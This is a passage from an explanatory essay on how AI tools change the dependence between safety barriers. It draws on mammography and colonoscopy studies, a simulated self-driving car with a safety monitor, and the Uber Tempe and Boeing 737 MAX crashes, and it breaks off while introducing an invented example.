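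The new arrangement cut the number of first and second readings by 46%, allowing for mammograms the AI could not process, but raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

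An AI's warnings can still lead to extra diagnoses when people are free to reject them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on a German programme in which software warned radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted the warning in 1,077 examinations, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Unlike the London arbitrators, they received warnings only about the mammograms that the software rated most suspicious.

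### Second readers who doubted the AI

In the London study, arbitrators knew which findings came from the AI. A smaller French experiment varied whether readers knew the source of the findings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. The second readers saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. In half the cases, they were told whether the marks came from a person or the AI.

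When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI rather than a human. Most of the difference came from false alarms, so the effect is the opposite of automation bias, at least when the AI raises an alarm. Second readers' correction rate also rose, from 13.6% to 19.1%, when they were told who had read first.

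The final decisions were nevertheless less accurate when the AI went first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers but raised many more false alarms, and second readers didn't remove enough of these to make up the difference. Some of the false alarms they did remove may have been easy to reject, since readers corrected 63% of those on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. The doubled odds could therefore reflect the kinds of mistakes the AI made as well as readers' greater suspicion of it.

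That suspicion led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, while they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. Sossavi and colleagues cite a follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD that similarly found that consensus meetings gave less weight to the AI's flags than to those of radiologists.

Second readers were much less effective when the first reader had marked nothing. Across both kinds of first reader, they missed 12% of all cancers but 62% (32 of 52) of those the first reader had missed. Multiplying the two readers' overall miss rates would therefore have greatly underestimated how often both missed a cancer. It is unclear from these figures how much of this was due to some cancers being harder to detect and how much to the second reader being influenced by the absence of marks.

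The experiment contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, which changes how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of mammograms in a test set where half showed cancer. In routine screening, radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms. AI support lowered the test figure to 46%. It reduced false alarms but also lowered the share of cancers found from 84% to 78%. Sossavi and colleagues' comparison between AI and human first readers is more informative than the absolute error rates in their experiment. Even after adjustment to a realistic share of cancers, their readers would have recalled 17% to 21% of women, compared with about 4% in the London study.

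### From screening to emergencies

Whether AI makes barriers fail together more often varied across these studies. Cancers that are hard for people to detect tended to be hard for the older software too, while Google's newer system flagged many that people had missed. The result also depended on how people used the output. An unmarked mammogram could wrongly reassure them, and they could reject a correct alarm because a machine had raised it. The same person may do both, so a general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other. MASAI shows that strongly dependent barriers can still protect well overall if the AI directs people's attention well enough.

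Applying these results to a chemical plant or an aircraft requires care, because a mammogram can wait for a second reading and a meeting, while a rising tank level or an obstacle on the road may leave only minutes or seconds. Without time for arbitration, designers must either let the AI's alarm trigger the safety action directly, which keeps its distinct contribution but also all its false alarms, or leave the decision to one hurried person.

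The consequences of a false alarm also differ between settings. A recall brings anxiety and further tests, but doctors can still find that nothing is wrong. The AI in the London study raised a false alarm for about 7% of women without cancer. At a tank that receives fifty deliveries a year, a trip with the same rate would stop three or four normal ones, and staff might soon be tempted to disable the trip. On a motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop can cause an accident.

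Screening also produces enough cancers to measure joint failure directly, and radiologists can learn from the women they recall. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers within about two years of screening. A fuel terminal may never experience the overfill its barriers are meant to prevent, so its operators and analysts do not get comparable feedback. A cancer also does not damage the barriers meant to detect it, whereas a fire can destroy cables, sensors and escape routes together.

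One part of MASAI does resemble monitoring for rare emergencies. Among mammograms that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found roughly one cancer for every 5,000 they read, and some of them read about that many mammograms in a year. A radiologist reading these cases therefore has little chance to discover that the software misses something.

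## How improving one barrier can weaken another

In the MASAI trial, the mammograms that the software assigned to a single radiologist almost never showed cancer. Any later barrier is in a similar position because it receives only what the earlier one lets through. Improving the first barrier reduces the number of demands on the second but also changes their mix. The second barrier's coverage, the share of those demands that it stops, can then fall even though it has not changed and shares nothing with the first.

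The field operator at the petrol tank, who checks the level without using the gauge, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that across many terminals, ordinary control fails 100 times, 80 times during slow deliveries and 20 times during fast ones. The operator catches 90% of the slow cases but only 10% of the fast ones, because a fast delivery usually overfills the tank before the next round. The terminals then introduce software that forecasts filling times, with two possible results:

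| | Control fails, slow deliveries | Control fails, fast deliveries | Operator's coverage | Overfills that get past the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Software prevents 60 slow failures | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Software also causes 10 fast failures | 20 | 30 | 42% | 29 |

In the second row, the operator's coverage drops sharply, but fewer overfills get through. In the third row, staff who rely on the forecasts also misjudge ten fast deliveries they would previously have judged correctly. Ordinary control still fails half as often as it did before the software, but more overfills get through.

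Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, studied the same problem in programs whose output another program checks. An improvement to the first program is certain to make the pair safer only if it removes failures without creating new ones. A repair that removes an error the checker used to catch but introduces one it cannot detect can make the pair less safe. The checker's coverage is defined only for the particular program it checks, so changing that program could in principle move the coverage to any value from zero to 100%, though Popov and Strigini think the extremes unlikely.

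They also warn against averaging a checker's success rates over all demands. If 95% of deliveries are slow, and the operator's success rate is 90% for slow deliveries and 10% for fast ones, weighting those rates by the number of deliveries gives a coverage of 86%. The true figure before the software was 74%, because fast deliveries went wrong more often than slow ones. The rates should be weighted by the number of first-barrier failures among slow and fast deliveries, and these weights change whenever that barrier does.

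### A learning driver and a fixed monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated self-driving car. A neural network, a kind of program that learns from data, drove the car directly from its sensor readings. The safety monitor was a conventional program with its own laser scanner. It compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and braked hard if the distance became too short.

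The researchers saved the driver at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios covered 150 routes through a simulated town, and each route had four random variations at each of four traffic levels. The default traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both.

Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. Coverage was the share of the driver's crashes that the monitor prevented.

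| Driver version | Default traffic: crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Doubled vehicles: crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
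| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitor's coverage in default traffic fell from 76% with version 2 of the driver to 57% with version 5. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Per kilometre, version 5 had about 0.21 fewer crashes that the monitor could prevent and about 0.03 more that it could not.

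The car becomes safer only if the driver's own crashes fall by a large enough proportion to make up for the monitor's lost coverage. With twice as many vehicles, the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, so the driver alone would have had to crash 37.5% less often to break even. Over the whole of training, the driver improved by more than that. From version 1 to version 5, crashes with the monitor fell by 45% in default traffic and by 27% with twice as many vehicles, although coverage fell in both cases.

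These results show that an argument for a vehicle's safety is unreliable if it assumes the monitor's coverage stays constant when the driver is updated. Under that assumption, an engineer could measure coverage once, measure how often each new driver gets into danger, and estimate the accident rate by multiplying that frequency by the share of dangers the monitor lets through. This takes far less testing than measuring the complete vehicle's accident rate after every update. But averaged over the four traffic levels, applying version 2's coverage to version 5 predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

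Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was very immature, and even the best driver crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic without the monitor. The simulation also left out accidents that a monitor can cause, such as rear-end collisions after sudden braking.

The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. Each crash rate in the table comes from no more than 600 runs, so the 4% increase between versions 2 and 5 in default traffic could easily be due to chance. However, version 5 with the monitor crashed more often than version 2 at all four traffic levels. Each run also ended at the first crash, so better drivers travelled further and may have met situations that worse ones never reached. No later study seems to have repeated the test with a better-trained driver,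 or trained the same driver several times to see how often the effect appears.

### When the later barrier is a person

Unlike the monitor in that experiment, a person may not always react to a given situation in the same way. Automation bias affects how someone uses a machine's output in a single case. Over time, the person's skill or vigilance may also fade because the machine handles most cases, and they may then do worse even when the machine is switched off.

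Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

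The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). In examinations without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. The software therefore seemed to help when compared with days without it, but not when compared with the period before it was introduced. If the decline is real, some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in their comparison groups had also been using it.

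The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

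Three months also seems short for specialists with decades of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the AI. That would be a loss of vigilance, and vigilance might return quickly.

Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

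| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had it, and they seemed to keep some of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the examinations. The results don't rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

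The two studies measured different things because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again.

A Japanese study was closer to the Polish situation, because AI was available in only half of the examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years and found no decline in detection rates in those done without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to do well. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a decline caused by AI.

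In all three studies, doctors knew when they were working without AI. To serve as a second barrier, they would have to notice growths that the software fails to mark while it is running. A doctor might search less carefully when relying on the software's marks than when working without it. None of these detection rates directly measures how often doctors notice growths that the software misses.

In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that AI does little to improve the detection of serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. If doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically, they may overlook the growths it marks poorly. Budzyń and colleagues had left most serrated growths out of their detection rate. In their reply, they agreed that the loss could be greater for these growths, but said that clinical trials would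 have to test this.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, objected to treating every such change as harm. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

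Patients may benefit overall even if unaided detection declines. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports a conference study that compared matched patients from before and after the introduction of AI. Between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, 0.11% of patients in the AI period developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% in the earlier period. Other improvements over time could explain some or all of this difference. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

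### Updates and changing data

A software update can change the mix of cases left for people even if their skill and vigilance stay the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. Two radiologists had already read each one in ordinary screening, so the software could not have influenced their readings. In the table, a cancer counts as missed by the software if its mammogram scored below 10, the highest risk score.

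| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers missed by the software, out of 937 | 205 | 159 |
| Of these, cancers that the radiologists found | 95 (46%) | 48 (30%) |
| Cancers that both missed | 110 | 111 |

The update cut the software's misses by 22%, but almost all of the improvement was on cancers that the radiologists had also found. The share of the software's misses that the radiologists caught therefore fell from 46% to 30%, although their judgements were the same. The number of cancers that both missed hardly changed, and some of these were probably invisible at screening. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the women whom the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774.

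Whether the update adds protection depends on the other barriers. If two radiologists read every mammogram and the software only adds warnings, these figures suggest little gain. But the update could help if the software decides who gets a second reader, as in MASAI. Of the 58 cancers that radiologists had found and whose score rose to 10, 23 had looked unsuspicious to one of the two radiologists, so a single reader could well have missed some of them.

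A new version of the AI may score individual patients differently even when the totals are stable. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rules, those 24 would no longer have had a second reader. A clinic that has learned which cancers the old version tended to miss may therefore be wrong about which ones the new version will miss.

An AI system's effect on other barriers can also change without any update, because its inputs change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it influence care. The team had used data from 2016 to set the AI's threshold for flagging women. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service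 and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team then raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Equipment may explain some of these changes. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women examined with a newer model of one manufacturer's X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for the older model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in Britain and found that image-processing software and settings differed between machines and over time. The audit did not test how much these differences affect AI.

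If the London services had been using the AI as a second reader, its extra flags would have gone to arbitration. In a simulation on the older mammograms, where the AI flagged only 6.5% of women, replacing the second reader with the AI increased arbitration readings by 60%. A 12% flag rate would have added considerably more readings, nearly all of them for false alarms. The arbitrators might then have had less time for each case, or become quicker to dismiss the AI's findings.

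For self-driving vehicles, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes in how a scene appears, such as those caused by fog or a faulty camera, from changes in the objects themselves, such as people wearing winter clothes when the pedestrian detector was trained in summer. A backup sensor can help with a faulty camera, but it does not improve the detector's ability to recognize a person in a heavy coat.

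Some effects of a change are much easier to notice than others. Kelly and colleagues saw the excess flags within about two weeks, but their 9,266 London cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to reveal a modest change in how many the AI missed. Counting missed cancers in the older data took 39 months of follow-up. A supplier may well replace a version of the AI before anyone can tell whether it misses the same cancers as the people who check it.

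## Two accidents followed barrier by barrier

Where accidents are too rare for anyone to count joint failures, investigators can trace what each barrier did in a single accident and why. A single case can show how one failure was connected to another, but not how often barriers fail together, because accident investigations usually begin only after every barrier has failed.

### A test car in Tempe

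On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

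The first barrier was perception, the software's ability to recognise what was ahead and predict its path. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
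| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

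Emergency braking was the next barrier. The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding it required harder braking than the design allowed. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so in such emergencies the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually.

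The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British research organisation Thatcham Research also staged the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

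The remaining barrier was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

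A camera in the car recorded her, so her supervisors could have discovered the habit. But they rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The company had reason to check, because between April 2017 and February 2018 video checks had identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy.

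The last intended barrier was the company's own risk assessment. The group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations handled safety as an additional duty and had no experience in safety management.

### How the failures at Tempe were connected

The software and the operator had different weaknesses, as a designer would want. Uber trained its operators on a closed course to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, a case its software handled badly. The streetlights were bright enough for an attentive person to see the woman, and nothing blocked the view. The operator therefore had a good chance of catching the software's error here.

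But the company had come to rely on one person's attention for nearly all of that protection. The one-second delay in braking was partly meant to give her time to act. The NTSB investigators accepted that such a delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system prone to false alarms. The delay became much more dangerous because the design also ruled out hard braking to soften a crash and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off.

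About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car to record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made this simpler, so Uber gave the task to the operator in the driver's seat and used the freed staff to run more cars. The decision removed a possible barrier and weakened another, since the remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. It also made checks on operators more important, but Uber did not increase them.

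A second operator might not have seen the pedestrian in time. In Skitka's simulator experiments, two-person crews missed about as many machine errors as people working alone. However, a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the first operator watching a television show. The second person may have helped mainly by keeping the first attentive, and a calculation that treats them as independent observers leaves out this effect.

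Even the state's rules gave some weight to the presence of an operator. An order issued that month required companies to confirm in writing that their test cars met certain requirements, but only if they tested the cars with nobody inside.

Investigators attributed the poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency to the company's inadequate safety culture. That description could fit almost any accident, but they also found, more specifically, that no one had the dedicated job of assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Engineers could disable one braking system and limit another while managers halved the crew, without anyone responsible for checking what safeguards would remain if the operator looked away.

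Uber had a technical reason for switching off the Volvo's automatic braking. The Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car had no rule for choosing between conflicting braking commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could operate together. Uber also eliminated the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this result does not show that removing the delay would have been harmless at the original speed.

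### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Tempe, decisions about the operator were the main reason the barriers were not independent. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a false reading from one sensor directly affected several barriers. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down.

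MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not use machine learning. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

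| Intended barrier | What it was meant to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | Measure the true angle on each side | The left sensor read far too high, and one reading was enough to activate MCAS |
| MCAS | Lower the nose when the angle was too high | It followed its rule, but on a false reading |
| Alerts and manuals | Help the crew identify the fault | Several alerts appeared together, and the manuals did not mention MCAS |
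| Pilots | Recognise the movement and counter it | One of three crews kept control |
| Maintenance | Correct faults between flights | The sensor fault remained after Lion Air's previous flight |
| Certification | Test the assumptions behind the design | The regulator accepted the assumptions about pilots |

The aircraft had a second angle sensor, and its reading differed from the first by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Comparing the two would have revealed a fault. But MCAS, as originally designed, could act on either sensor alone, so the second sensor provided no protection against a fault in the first.

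### One false reading and one shared assumption

The false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to interpret these alerts while the nose repeatedly dropped. Under the rules of layer of protection analysis, the pilots did not count as an independent barrier, because the false reading that created the danger also gave them misleading signs of what it was.

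To see how pilots would respond if MCAS acted when it should not, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and could tell that the nose was going down. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement, so the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings never activated. In effect, Boeing tested the human barrier under easier conditions than pilots would face in a real failure.

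Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and act immediately, so it rated the hazard "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing's confidence in the pilots therefore reduced the protection required of the other barriers, including the sensor arrangement that would make the pilots' task so difficult.

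Certification did not catch the mistake. Boeing's assumptions matched guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which also expected pilots to act immediately to reduce heavy control forces. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. Checking whether a manufacturer has followed the guidance does not reveal an error in the guidance, just as checking programs against a shared specification does not reveal an error in the specification.

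The crews also lacked the information they needed. Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the training had covered MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post. The omission may also have weakened maintenance, since pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not name it in a fault report. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same sensor fault on the same aircraft. The captain cut off power to the stabiliser, restored it, and cut it off again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight.

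After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and another warning light. But the written fault entry was incomplete and the fault went uncorrected, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. One barrier's successful recovery had produced a warning that could have prevented the next demand on the barriers.

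That earlier flight also shows that the pilots' barrier was of some use. The next Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest that power to the stabiliser was back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

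Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. According to Flightradar24, the final report from Ethiopian investigators names only MCAS activation as the probable cause. NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had contributed even more than the design and certification mistakes.

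The case for dependence holds even if better flying could have saved the aircraft, because the false reading raised the chance that the pilots would fail just when MCAS made their intervention necessary. In a statement from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what crews faced when several alarms sounded together.

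MCAS was a simple rule, so the case also shows that automation can link barriers without learning or behaving unpredictably. An engineer could have worked out in advance what MCAS would do with a false reading. A learned controller that depended on one input in the same way would be at least as dangerous, and its response to a false reading would probably be harder to predict.

### The case against counting barriers

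These accidents seem to support a long-standing criticism of layered defence, which is that counting barriers directs attention to the wrong thing. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made one version of the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, he argued, parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called these properties interactive complexity and tight coupling. Where a system has both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, and extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions of their own. (The political scientist Scott Sagan later developed this argument about redundancy.)

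Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations must keep a process within safe limits, and they need correct information about its state to do so. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as specified, because the specification was wrong for the circumstances or a controller had incorrect information about them. On this view, a list of barriers and their failure rates can look reassuring but omit interactions that could lead to an accident.

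Much of what happened at Tempe fits Leveson's description. The driving system reported no sensor or system faults. The software delayed braking because engineers had programmed it to, and the Volvo's emergency brakes were off because engineers had disabled them. MCAS also followed its design. A search for broken equipment alone would have found nothing at Tempe and a faulty sensor on the MAX.

Leveson criticises the Swiss cheese model itself. She calls it a reinvention of the domino model, published by the safety engineer H. W. Heinrich in 1931, in which each event triggers the next. She also objects to the Swiss cheese model's assumption of a single root cause, its emphasis on human error and its neglect of systemic factors.

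Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rejects each of these charges. In a row of dominoes, the first fall is enough to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model an accident requires every barrier to fail, and normally the next barrier stops the sequence. The fuller version of Reason's diagram, from 1997, also includes organisational causes, which may lie dormant for years. Hopkins sees nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and considers it very similar to Reason's. He was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, but the evidence supports him on the domino comparison. The Lion Air aircraft had the same false reading on its previous flight and landed safely, so the reading alone was not enough to cause a crash.

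Hopkins is less convincing on independence. He accepts that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he puts this in a footnote and adds that it is not the model's fault. This lack of independence was the central problem on the MAX. An analyst can fit a false reading that both activates MCAS and confuses the pilots into the picture of separate slices, but nothing in that picture prompts the analyst to look for one.

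An article in Safeguard, a New Zealand safety magazine, makes another criticism, that the Swiss cheese model is a static picture and cannot capture the gradual erosion of defences. Tempe is a good example. A diagram of the car's barriers from the summer of 2017 would have included a second person, who was gone by the winter. An analyst could have found the change by redrawing the diagram later, so this is partly a criticism of how often people use the model.

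Other researchers have kept the model and extended it. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) concludes from the model's history that its systemic foundations keep it relevant, but encourages researchers to keep developing alternatives. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) applies a version of the model to the Tempe crash to look for hidden causes at every level, from the car to the organisations around it. It also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate what people should have anticipated. This bias is a serious problem for any account of a past accident, but it does not excuse the main omission at Tempe, because Uber was already training its operators for pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks.

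### How well each account explains the accidents

Perrow's account explains some of what happened. The interference between the two sets of radars is a clear case of one safety device complicating another, and MCAS, which Boeing added to improve handling, became a hazard. Events were also tightly coupled. At Tempe, 1.2 seconds were left once the software recognised the emergency, and MCAS's movements were five seconds apart.

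But foreseeable dangers were enough to cause both accidents. A person crossing a road at night is an ordinary danger. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote in a statement published with its report that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place". The second MAX crash came more than four months after the first had exposed the danger of MCAS. Perrow's theory may explain why complex systems keep having accidents, but here it makes the results of specific, correctable decisions seem too inevitable.

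Leveson's account explains more, including the devices that worked as designed. In both cases, it finds that people responsible for control lacked information they needed. Uber's supervisors did not know what operators were doing, MAX pilots did not know about MCAS, and Boeing did not know how pilots would respond to the full set of alerts. The account's weakness is that an investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control, and that description does not by itself establish which missing control would have made the most difference.

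Barrier analysis is better for testing individual barriers, because an analyst can restore one at a time and ask whether the accident would still have happened, as Volvo did in its simulations. Volvo found that the car's own brakes would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations, which is more useful to a designer than a general finding of poor control. The same method would have been misleading for the MAX if an analyst had assumed that the pilots would perform as they did in Boeing's simulator tests, because those tests left out the alerts.

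The two approaches work well together if analysts record, beside each barrier, what its designers assumed about the others. For Tempe, they would have written "the operator is watching" beside the delayed braking, the single-person crew and the infrequent video checks, and for the MAX, "the pilots will respond at once" beside the hazard rating and the certification. When several barriers rely on the same assumption, they can all fail if it is wrong.

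## How dependence between barriers is measured

To find out how often two barriers fail together, an analyst needs to know what each did on the same demands, because their separate failure rates don't determine how often the failures overlap. The basic record is a table that counts the demands on which both barriers worked, only the first failed, only the second failed, and both failed.

### Four counts and what they reveal

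Suppose that a group of fuel terminals stages 1,000 harmless test spills to see how well a camera system and the field operators detect them. The operators do not see the camera's result. The counts are invented:

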